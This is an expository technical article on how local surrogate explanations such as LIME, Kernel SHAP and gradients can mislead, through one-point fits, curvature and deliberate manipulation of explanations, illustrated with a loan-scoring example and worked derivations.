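# When local surrogate explanations mislead: fits that hold at a single point, and deliberate tampering

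## What a local surrogate explanation claims

A local surrogate explanation describes one decision of a complex model with a much simpler model, usually a linear one, that imitates the complex model on inputs close to that case. The simple model is called the local surrogate, and its few coefficients serve as the explanation. The complex model is a black-box model, meaning a user can submit an input and read the output, but its workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. Deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are the usual examples.

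Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a black-box model and refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 0.50. One applicant scores 0.71. The refusal letter gives three reasons, each with a weight: two or more missed payments (+0.21), debts above 45% of income (+0.14), and more than six years in the same job (−0.06). Positive weights count towards refusal and negative weights against it. The numbers are made up, but common explanation software produces lists of this form.

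The list may not show why the bank said no, though most applicants would read it that way. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, counts inaccuracy, instability and susceptibility to misleading explanations among the limitations of current techniques. The conclusions an applicant can draw from the list depend on where the three weights come from.

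### The LIME procedure

The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs. By December 2024, more than 1,000 articles included the method's full name in their title, abstract or keywords, according to *Green LIME* (2025).

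The applicant's record is the explained input, written $x_0$. LIME first converts it into yes/no statements that a person can read. For a text, each statement records whether a certain word is present; for an image, whether a patch of similar pixels is visible; for a table, typically whether a value lies in the same range as the applicant's. All the statements are true of $x_0$.

1. The software generates perturbations, which are synthetic inputs made by altering the explained input. Each one makes some of the statements false.
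2. It submits every perturbation to the black-box model and records the output.
3. It gives each perturbation a weight that falls with distance from $x_0$.
4. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, with the yes/no statements as variables, so that errors on heavily weighted perturbations cost more. It allows only a few non-zero coefficients.
5. It reports those coefficients as the explanation.

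Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x_0) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; L(f, g, \pi_{x_0}) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, $G$ is the family of simple models on offer, $g$ is one candidate from that family, and $\xi(x_0)$ is the winning candidate. The function $\pi_{x_0}$ assigns the weights. The loss $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ under those weights, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In the linear version,

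$$L = \sum_{z} \pi_{x_0}(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_{x_0}(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_0, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is a perturbation, $z'$ is its yes/no version and $D$ is a measure of distance. The penalty is infinite if $g$ has more than $K$ non-zero coefficients and zero otherwise. An exact search over all sets of $K$ features would take too long, so the original algorithm picks $K$ features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimates their weights by least squares.

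The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how fast a perturbation's weight falls with distance. The weight is about 0.37 at a distance of one kernel width and about 0.02 at two. The neighbourhood is the region, or weighted set of inputs, around the explained input that is used to fit or judge the surrogate. In LIME, the perturbations and the kernel width together define the neighbourhood.

Users rarely set these things by hand. For tables, the documentation of the LIME software gives defaults of 5,000 perturbations, at most ten features, ranges cut at the quartiles of the training data, and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The software also draws numerical values by default from a normal distribution around the mean of the training data, not around the explained input, so only the weights make the default method local. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*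 calls this sampling problematic, but notes that a wide spread makes it more likely that some perturbations get a different prediction, which the surrogate needs to learn anything. There seems to be no published reason for the figure of 0.75, and *Green LIME* reports that researchers still disagree about how to choose the width.

### Kernel SHAP and additivity

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, keeps the weighted regression and changes the weights. It treats each perturbation as a subset of the applicant's features. Features in the subset keep their values, and the method averages over typical values of the others. With $M$ features in all and $|z'|$ of them present, the weight is

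$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 1/4 to a perturbation that keeps three of them, 1/8 to one that keeps two, and 1/4 to one that keeps only one. A synthetic applicant who shares one feature with the real applicant therefore counts as much as one who shares three, whereas LIME's kernel would give more weight to the one who shares three. "Local" in Kernel SHAP means that the explanation is about this applicant, not that it covers only small changes to this applicant.

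The formula gives infinite weight to the empty subset and to the full one. These weights force the regression through two points exactly, which yields the additivity property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x_0) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

The baseline $\phi_0$ is the model's average output when it has no information about the applicant, and $\phi_i$ is the share credited to feature $i$. If the bank's model averages 0.22 and predicts 0.71 for this applicant, the shares must add up to the difference, 0.49. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of shares satisfies this equation and two further conditions. An absent feature must receive nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. These shares are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players.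 LIME's weights do not produce Shapley values, so its coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

A share is also different from a slope. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the share of feature $i$ as $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average. An applicant with exactly average debts gets a share of zero for debt even if the model penalises debt steeply, so a zero share doesn't mean that borrowing more is harmless.

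### The gradient as the limit of a small neighbourhood

A third kind of explanation uses the gradient of $f$ at $x_0$ instead of a regression. The gradient lists the slope of the output in each feature at that point. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed the gradient of the predicted class probability as an explanation. A local surrogate such as LIME's becomes the gradient when its neighbourhood shrinks to the single point $x_0$.

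Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, supplied the main step. They studied a version of LIME for continuous features which drops the yes/no statements, draws each perturbation $a$ from a normal distribution with centre $x_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and fits an unweighted linear regression. With unlimited perturbations, the coefficient of feature $i$ is

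$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\right]$$

The surrogate's coefficient is thus the model's average slope over the neighbourhood. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the neighbourhood shrinks and, for a smooth model, the average tends to the slope at $x_0$.

With a single feature, a perturbation is $x_0 + \sigma u$, where $u$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the model's output is $f(x_0) + f'(x_0)\sigma u + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(x_0)\sigma^2 u^2$ plus smaller terms. In the covariance of this output with $\sigma u$, the constant contributes nothing, and neither does the squared term, because $u^3$ averages to zero. The linear term contributes $f'(x_0)\sigma^2$, and dividing by the variance $\sigma^2$ gives $f'(x_0)$.

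Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and the plain gradient, all fit a linear model to $f$ around $x_0$. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error they use.

Standard LIME does not reach the limit, however, because its yes/no statements leave a gap between $x_0$ and the nearest perturbation. If that gap is 1 and the kernel width is 0.1, the nearest perturbation has a weight of $e^{-100}$, and the regression is in effect fitted to a single point. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure on a table of wine measurements, where LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero at a width of 0.1. The paper's remedy is to draw continuous perturbations at the scale of the width, which restores convergence to the gradient. Even then, the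 gradient may be useless. The output of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Three claims in one list

The applicant may conclude from the letter that the list accounts for the score of 0.71, that it describes how the model treats similar applications, or that it names what drives the bank's decisions. Each conclusion requires different evidence.

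The surrogate reproduces the score if $g(x_0)$ equals $f(x_0)$. If the bank's surrogate has an intercept of 0.38, its output for the applicant is 0.38 + 0.21 + 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.67, which misses the score by 0.04. Gaps like this are normal for LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved for a slightly simplified version of LIME that the error at the explained input is generally not zero even when the black-box model is linear, because yes/no statements cannot reproduce a sloping line. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the gap for 250 records from a US census dataset, with a random forest as the black-box model. The gap averaged 0.089 with LIME's own perturbations and 0.043 when the perturbations were resampled real records. Kernel SHAP has no gap when solved exactly, but only because its weights force the two values to match,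 so this match is not evidence of anything else.

The claim about similar applications concerns fidelity, the agreement between surrogate and model over a stated set of inputs. Burger measures it as the average squared disagreement,

$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[(g(X) - f(X))^2\bigr]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs on which one chooses to test the surrogate. The choice of $\mu$ matters a great deal. Burger explained 50 points near the decision boundary of a small neural network and found an average disagreement of 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a short distance of the explained inputs. Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so the overall score barely registered them. Han and colleagues proved a more general result. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least as large as the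 smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple family could achieve over all inputs. To ask for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is, in their word, "futile".

For this reason, *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the input paired with a simple classifier that applies within it. The bank's letter gives the classifier but not the region, so an applicant who plans to cut debts from 50% of income to 40% cannot tell whether the weight of +0.14 still holds at 40%.

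High fidelity does not establish that the list names what drives the decisions, which is the most ambitious reading and, I think, the most natural one. In the census experiment, Burger fitted several surrogates to the same random forest and changed only how the perturbations combined real values. Average disagreement on held-out neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 16% to 20% of cases, against 8% when Burger drew a fresh sample by the same method. Surrogates that imitate the model about equally well can therefore put different reasons at the top of the letter.

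A surrogate can also omit a feature that matters. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$, in which the two features count equally. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. Changing only the kernel width, to 0.53, made the coefficient of $x_2$ vanish. A surrogate is also limited to the features used to build it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. A list of image patches can't express that rule, because the tone is in all of them.

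### Two ways to mislead

The gaps between these claims allow two kinds of failure, and the bank's letter could look the same in either case. The first is a one-point explanation, which is right at the explained input but wrong over the range in which the applicant would use it. It arises by accident where the model's output bends sharply and the surrogate has a small kernel width, and it can happen even when everyone is honest and the software works as designed. The second is tampering, a deliberate change to the model, the input or the explanation procedure that makes the explanation misleading. Tampering can, for instance, make an unfair model appear fair, which researchers call fairwashing.

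## How a surrogate can match a model at one point and nowhere else

A surrogate can match a model at only one point when it fits a straight line to an output that curves. The more sharply the output curves, the smaller the region around that point where the line stays accurate.

### The error of a tangent

For a smooth model, the narrowest linear surrogate is the tangent at the explained input, the line that shares the model's value and slope there. Garreau and von Luxburg call it "the best linear approximation one could hope for", which is true at very small distances. Taylor's theorem gives its error further out. For a step $h$ away from $x_0$,

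$$f(x_0 + h) = \underbrace{f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0) \cdot h}_{\text{tangent}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\, h^{\top} H(c)\, h}_{\text{error}}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how fast each slope changes as each feature moves. The point $c$ lies somewhere on the straight path from $x_0$ to $x_0 + h$. If the curvature along that path never exceeds $M$ in any direction, the error is at most

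$$\tfrac{1}{2} M \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Doubling the step therefore quadruples the possible error. A reader who tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ can rely on the tangent out to a distance of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon / M}$, and that distance halves if the model bends four times as sharply. The length of the step combines the changes in all features, so if an applicant changes 100 features by the same small amount, the squared length and the possible error are both 100 times what they would be for changing one.

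Neither the number of perturbations nor the steepness of the model appears in the bound. Even a very steep straight line has no curvature, so its tangent matches it everywhere.

### A model with a ripple

Consider a model with a single feature,

$$f(x) = x + 0.3 \sin(20x)$$

The output follows the line $y = x$ with a ripple of height 0.3 that repeats every 0.314. The slope is $1 + 6\cos(20x)$, which ranges from −5 to 7. The second derivative is $-120\sin(20x)$, so $M$ is 120.

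Take two explained inputs, $x_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.157$, which lie half a ripple apart. The model's outputs are 0 and 0.157, so these are similar cases with similar results. For each, draw perturbations from a normal distribution with centre $x_0$ and standard deviation $s$, the width of the neighbourhood, and fit a line by least squares. By the result of Agarwal and colleagues given earlier, the fitted slope is the average of $f'$ over the perturbations. The average of $\cos(20(x_0 + su))$ over a standard normal $u$ is $\cos(20x_0)\,e^{-(20s)^2/2}$, which gives

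$$\text{slope} = 1 + 6\cos(20x_0)\,e^{-200 s^2}$$

The exponential factor controls how much the ripple affects the explanation. It is 0.98 at a width of 0.01 and 0.0003 at a width of 0.2. The table also gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the line reproduces within the neighbourhood.

| Width $s$ | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.157 | $R^2$ at 0 | $R^2$ at 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
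| 0.01 | 6.88 | −4.88 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The two narrow fits are almost perfect inside their neighbourhoods, with a typical error of about 0.001, but they contradict each other. If $f$ were a bank's risk score, the first applicant would learn that a higher $x$ counts heavily towards refusal, while the second, who is nearly the same, would learn that it counts heavily against refusal.

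Neither line is accurate at the other case. The line fitted at 0 predicts 6.88 × 0.157 = 1.08 at 0.157, where the model gives 0.157. The line fitted at 0.157 predicts 0.92 at 0, where the model gives 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, the Taylor bound guarantees that the tangent at 0 is accurate out to a distance of 0.029. The tangent actually stays within tolerance out to about 0.051, a third of the way to the other case.

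The curvature at both explained inputs is exactly zero, because $\sin(20x)$ is zero there. Someone who computed the second derivative only at the explained input would conclude that the model is straight. But the model bends most sharply a quarter of a ripple away, and the Taylor formula accounts for that bend because $c$ can be anywhere on the path.

The width of 0.2 recovers the trend and predicts the output at 0.157 almost exactly, but it misses the ripple, so its typical error inside the neighbourhood is 0.21. The intermediate width of 0.1 works poorly at 0.157, where its line fits hardly better than a constant. The slope there changes sign at a width of about 0.095, so whoever sets the width decides whether the feature appears to raise or lower the score. An analyst choosing among the three widths by $R^2$ would pick 0.01 in both cases.

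### Too few perturbations

People also say an explanation overfits when the surrogate fits chance patterns in a small sample of perturbations. Holding back some data to test the fit is standard in machine learning, but Han and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not hold back any perturbations, and so can "overfit to a small number of perturbations".

Variation between runs is a different fault, and more perturbations cure it. With 5,000 perturbations at a width of 0.01, the slope at 0 in the ripple example varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.004. With unlimited perturbations it settles at 6.88 and comes no closer to 1. Testing on held-back perturbations would not help either, because they come from the same narrow neighbourhood, where the line is right. For similar reasons, *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*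 (2020) gives little importance to whether a surrogate generalises to fresh draws from the normal distribution that produced its training points. It instead studies whether explanations fitted around some inputs also suit unseen inputs nearby, which is much closer to what an applicant needs.

In practice the two faults often occur together. The LIME software relies on weights alone to make the fit local, so with a small kernel width, few perturbations have much influence on the fit. The *LIME Pitfalls* slides from the course Interpretable Machine Learning warn that a small width risks fitting noise for this reason. Suppose there are ten independent features, the perturbations follow a standard normal distribution around the explained input, and the weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. At a kernel width of 2.4, 5,000 perturbations are equivalent to about 3,500 equally weighted ones. At a width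 of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two. An analyst who narrows the width and sees erratic coefficients is probably seeing the effect of this shortage. Adding enough perturbations steadies the coefficients, but they may still describe the model only at a single point.

### Stability between reruns

An explanation can thus be stable across runs yet hold at only one point. In the ripple example, the narrow fit is the more stable one. The standard deviation of the slope at 0 across runs of 5,000 perturbations is about 0.004 at a width of 0.01 and about 0.04 at a width of 0.1. The narrow neighbourhood contains almost no bend, so the slope depends little on which perturbations the software draws. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found in their experiments that explanations with a smaller variance stabilised with fewer perturbations. Their theoretical bound on the number required instead grows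 as the width shrinks towards zero, but they report that it far exceeds the number needed in practice.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures three properties separately: fidelity within the neighbourhood, stability across repeated runs for the same input, and regularity, the average cosine similarity between an input's explanation and those of its neighbours. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of coefficients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The narrow fits in the ripple example do very well on fidelity and stability, but their regularity is −1 when the other case is the only neighbour.

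A theorem by Agarwal and colleagues shows what a wider neighbourhood buys. For their continuous version of LIME, with unlimited perturbations, the explanations of two inputs can differ by at most

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f \rVert_{\max}}{2\sigma} \times \text{distance between the inputs}$$

In the ripple example the steepest slope is 7, so the two explanations can differ by at most 2.7 at a width of 0.2 and at most 55 at a width of 0.01. The actual differences are 0.004 and 11.8, so the bound is loose, but it correctly shows that small widths are the dangerous ones.

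### Wide fits that miss the explained input

A surrogate fitted over a wide neighbourhood can instead be least accurate near the input it is meant to explain. This happened with Burger's small neural network, which separated two interlocking half-moons of points. The perturbations had a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with the bends in the network's decision boundary. At the explained inputs, the surrogates' probabilities differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. Within a distance of 0.3 from those inputs, the surrogates' squared error was on average only about a quarter lower than that of always predicting the network's average output.

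Narrowing the kernel does not always fix this. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) applied LIME to half-moon data and found that its line did not follow the nearby boundary, even with the kernel width reduced from the default of about 1.06 for two features to 0.5. *LIME Pitfalls* attributes the problem to drawing perturbations from the whole input space, which lets features with a global influence mask features that matter only locally. In a decision tree, for instance, splits near the root affect almost every input, while splits near the leaves affect only a few.

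A surrogate limited to a few features can also fail to match the model at the input it is meant to explain. In a credit example from the same slides, a random forest gave one applicant a probability of 0.143, while a linear surrogate restricted to three features gave 0.283. A more flexible surrogate with all nine features gave 0.148, but its explanation could not be presented as three reasons in a letter.

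An analyst can use a single query to compare $g(x_0)$ with $f(x_0)$ and see whether the surrogate misses the model's output at that point. A surrogate that matches the model only at $x_0$ passes this check by definition, so the check can't detect it.

### Whether "overfitting" is the right word

The line fitted narrowly around 0 has two parameters, the model's outputs contain no noise, and the line predicts new perturbations from its neighbourhood almost perfectly. It is therefore not overfitted, since an overfitted model has learned the noise in its training data and errs on new data of the same kind. The line's slope is also very close to the model's true slope at 0.

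Gaudel and colleagues defend gradient explanations on the ground that a gradient has a definite meaning, which is how much each feature contributes to the rate of change at the point. Yet they dismiss a random forest's zero gradient as useless because the information is "too local". Agarwal and colleagues repeat the common complaint that a smooth model's derivative may fluctuate sharply at small scales, so the slope at one point means less than the average slope at nearby points.

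These positions conflict only when the purpose of the explanation is left unstated. An engineer may want to know whether a rounding error of 0.005 in $x$ matters. The true change in the output is 0.035. The narrow line predicts 0.034 and the line of width 0.2 predicts 0.005, so the wide fit would mislead the engineer. For an applicant who plans to move $x$ from 0 to 0.157, the narrow fit is the misleading one. For a move of 0.079, a quarter of a ripple, none of the slopes in the table is much use. The output rises by 0.38, while the narrow line predicts 0.54 and the wide one 0.08.

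For the applicant, the narrow fit shows the same symptom as overfitting: the error is small on the inputs the software used for fitting and large on the inputs where the applicant uses the explanation. Fitting the first set of inputs better cannot remove the mismatch between the two sets. A one-point explanation is therefore defined relative to the region in which a reader would apply it, so the same coefficients can be a one-point explanation for an applicant and a sound one for an engineer.

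Most recipients are probably closer to the applicant. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that people use explanations to draw conclusions about other inputs. Someone given a gradient may take it as evidence of what moderate changes would do, and a doctor may use a patient's Shapley values to judge what would happen if they acted on the highlighted feature. They base this on earlier literature, not on an experiment with readers. They also accept that an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm where explanations serve as rough heuristics, as in debugging or exploring data.

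### What a slope rules out

Günther and colleagues ask what a reader can safely conclude from an explanation. Suppose the reader knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and knows its output at $x_0$. The explanation is informative if it narrows the model's possible outputs at other inputs. More exactly, for a random sample of inputs, there must be a positive probability that the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction at $x_0$ alone left open.

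The value and gradient at one point determine a straight line completely. But Günther and colleagues proved that for differentiable functions that stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a straight line, a gradient rules out nothing, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The ripple model belongs to this class for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.3.

The proof starts with any function in the class that has the right output at $x_0$, and any finite sample of other inputs. Some small region around $x_0$ contains none of these inputs, so we can bend the function inside that region until its slope at $x_0$ equals the reported one, without changing its outputs on the sample. The reported slope is therefore compatible with all of those outputs.

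A limit on how steep the model may be does not help, because the bend can be very short. A limit on how fast the gradient changes does help, if it comes with a limit on steepness:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y) \rVert \le M \lVert x - y \rVert$$

For smooth functions, this is the same $M$ as in the Taylor bound, so two quite different arguments lead to the same condition. The reader also needs to know $M$, which a list of three weighted reasons does not provide.

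The negative result holds for any finite number of gradients, so collecting more explanations does not avoid it. SHAP values have a similar problem. In the common version that fills in missing features independently, even exact SHAP values rule out nothing when the model may be a decision tree of unlimited depth. They become informative once the depth is limited.

In the theorem, an explanation is "informative" even if it constrains the model only in a minute region around $x_0$. With $M$ at 120, the slope of the ripple model is informative in this sense but useless to the applicant. The negative half of the theorem counts only functions that the reader can rule out with certainty. Someone with good reason to think sharp ripples unlikely could still draw probable conclusions from a slope, a case that Günther and colleagues leave to future research.

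### Three concentric spheres

A sine wave is unlikely to be deployed as a model, but the same problem can arise when the classes have a simple shape. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, gives an example in which no linear explanation can be both accurate and widely applicable.

For a model that outputs only plus or minus, the local loss is the probability that the surrogate and the model disagree on a random real case from the region the explanation covers. The local mass is the share of all real cases that fall in that region. An explanation that covers only the point $x_0$ has a local loss of zero, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call such explanations "obviously worthless".

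In their example, the real cases lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, a third on each, with radii $1-\alpha$, $1$ and $1+\beta$. The model outputs plus on the inner and outer spheres and minus on the middle one. Let $x_0$ be any point on the outer sphere, let the region be any ball containing $x_0$, and let the surrogate be any linear classifier. By the theorem, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most $3^{1-d}$.

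With five features, an explanation with a loss below 1/6 covers at most one case in 81. With ten features, the limit is one in 19,683, and with twenty, it is about one in 1.2 billion, or roughly seven of the world's eight billion people.

A linear classifier divides space with a flat surface, and the spheres curve away from it. A flat surface that touches the middle sphere separates it from the outer sphere only within an angle of about $\sqrt{2\beta}$ from the point of contact. The proof sets $\beta = 1/(3584d^2)$, so in ten dimensions the angle is 0.14 degrees. In a larger ball, we can pair each point of the middle sphere with the point of the outer sphere directly above it. The classifier gets both right only if its surface passes between them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that this happens for at most a third of the pairs, so the classifier errs on at least a third of the points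 on those two spheres. The same holds for the middle and inner spheres. One of these two combinations makes up at least half of the real cases in the ball, so the classifier errs on at least 1/6 of all the real cases there.

One step of the proof in the July 2024 preprint relies on the false claim that a cap reaching 60 degrees from its centre covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of a sphere. On an ordinary sphere, with $d = 3$, such a cap covers a quarter, not a ninth. The conclusion still seems to hold, because the gaps between the spheres are so thin that a flat surface fails even on much smaller caps.

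That thinness also limits how far the example applies to real models. In ten dimensions the outer gap is about three millionths of the radius, and the inner gap is far smaller. Few real tables record anything so precisely, and a model that changed its answer over such a distance would be suspect for other reasons. The loss of 1/6 is also not hopeless, since a surrogate that always answered plus would be wrong on a third of all cases. The theorem shows that accuracy and coverage can be incompatible for every linear explanation on a ball, but not how often this happens.

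Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a plausibility argument, without measurements, that explanations of image classifiers have tiny local mass in practice. They argue that a map of important pixels is so specific to one picture that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on any other natural image. An auditor would therefore have almost no real cases to check it against. The argument is convincing for photographs with many thousands of pixels, but much less so for a loan table with a handful of columns.

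## Why sharp bends in a network make explanations change between near-identical inputs

Sharp bends limit how far a single explanation reaches. They can also give two near-identical inputs very different explanations even when the model's output is the same for both. In the ripple model, the two outputs were only similar, but in a model with more than one feature they can match exactly.

### Surfaces of equal output

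In a model with two features, the inputs that receive the same score form a contour, like a line on a map that joins places of equal height. With $d$ features, they form a surface of $d-1$ dimensions. A tiny step along this surface leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the surface and is therefore normal (at right angles) to it.

Where the surface is flat, its normal points in one direction, so the gradients at neighbouring inputs rank the features identically. The normal turns as the surface bends. On a circle of radius $r$, a step of length $s$ turns the normal by $s/r$ radians, and the rate of turning, $1/r$, is the circle's curvature. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, so geometers describe it at each point by $d-1$ principal curvatures. The largest in absolute value, $|\lambda_{\max}|$, is the fastest rate at which the normal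 can turn. Principal curvatures depend on the second derivatives that also determine the error of a tangent, divided by the length of the gradient.

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The surfaces of equal output in such a network are made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The curvature is zero on each piece and infinite at a kink. A small example is

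$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3\max(0, x_2)$$

The inputs (1, −0.01) and (0.97, 0.01) both score exactly 1 and lie 0.036 apart. The gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (1, 3) at the second, and the angle between these gradients is 72 degrees. If the inputs were loan applicants, the first would learn that $x_2$ does not affect the score, and the second that it counts three times as much as $x_1$.

### The curvature bound

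Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this picture into a theorem. They replaced ReLU with softplus, a version with a rounded corner:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the corner, and as $\beta$ grows without limit softplus becomes ReLU. Let $n = \nabla g / \lVert \nabla g \rVert$ be the gradient of a softplus network $g$, scaled to length 1. For two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface of equal output,

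$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood. The theorem requires that the surface be in one piece there and that the gradient's length be at least some positive number $c$. The constant $C$ is a sum of products of the sizes of the layers' weights, divided by $c$. Large weights and a nearly flat output therefore both loosen the bound.

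A single unit shows where $\beta$ and the weights come from. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, consider $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. Between two inputs, the factor $H'$ changes by at most the largest value of $|H''|$ times $\lVert w \rVert$ times the distance, so

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \max|H''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

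For softplus, the largest second derivative is $\beta/4$. The gradient of a single unit always points along $w$, so only its length can change. In a network that adds up units with different weights, one unit's gradient can grow while another's does not, which changes the direction of the total gradient.

In the two-feature example, replacing the kink with softplus at $\beta = 10$ reduces the angle between the two explanations from 72 degrees to 2.6 degrees, if we adjust $x_1$ slightly to keep the outputs equal. The contour's largest curvature is about 3, so the theorem limits the change to 0.11, and the actual change is 0.046. At $\beta = 1000$ the limit is more than 12, which is uninformative because two arrows of length 1 can differ by at most 2. For a real ReLU network the limit is infinite. The theorem therefore explains why explanations can change abruptly but doesn't predict how often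 they do.

The distance between inputs also matters, and in the theorem it is the length of the path along the surface. On a strongly curved surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so images that look the same to a person may be far apart by this measure.

### Altered images with chosen explanations

Experiments in the same paper motivated the theorem. Dombrowski and colleagues took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered photographs in ways a viewer would hardly notice. They aimed to keep the classifier's output constant while making the explanation resemble one they had picked in advance, usually that of an unrelated photograph. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that its explanation resembled that of a picture of a cat.

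They did this for 100 randomly selected images with each of six explanation methods that map important pixels. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Three other network designs gave similar results. Earlier work had held only the predicted class fixed, so the explanation might have changed because the output had. Here the output hardly changed, so the fault lies with the explanation. However, the theorem covers only the plain gradient, and the experiments did not include LIME or SHAP.

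Random noise can also disturb an explanation. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy fell only mildly, but the gradient maps from before and after the noise was added had an average correlation of 0.32. The researchers also generalised the theorem to inputs whose outputs differ a little. If the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$ in size, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the two inputs.

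### Smoothing the explanation

Based on this bound, the 2019 paper proposes a simple remedy, which is to keep the trained network for predictions but compute the explanation from a copy in which softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, replaces ReLU. On altered images, this recovered much of the original explanation. The smoothed explanation was also considerably more resistant to manipulation than the plain gradient, even when the images were altered specifically to change it.

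SmoothGrad, an older method, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), it was meant to even out local fluctuations in the gradient and bring out features with a strong global effect but a small local slope. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over a certain bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. Their proof treats the noise as identical in every direction, which is only approximately true of that distribution. For deeper networks, they observed that SmoothGrad and the softplus copy produce similar maps. The softplus copy needs one gradient computation, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

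With normally distributed noise and unlimited samples, SmoothGrad's average gradient equals the explanation from the continuous version of LIME at the same width, by the formula given earlier. Widening a surrogate's neighbourhood therefore smooths its explanations in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues tested both methods with a smoothing width of 1, comparing each input's explanation with those of ten random neighbours about 0.1 away in each feature. On three datasets, the largest difference approached zero as the number of perturbations grew. SmoothGrad settled after about 200 perturbations, fewer than the surrogate needed.

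### The smoothed explanation describes another function

Stability alone is easy to achieve. A bank that sent every applicant the same three reasons would have perfectly stable explanations, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that naively minimising sensitivity leads to constant explanations like these.

Smoothing has a milder form of this fault. In the two-feature example, averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 gives $x_2$ a weight of 1.43 for one applicant and 1.57 for the other, so their explanations nearly agree. But the slope of the bank's model in $x_2$ is always either 0 or 3, so these weights are correct only for a smoothed version of the model.

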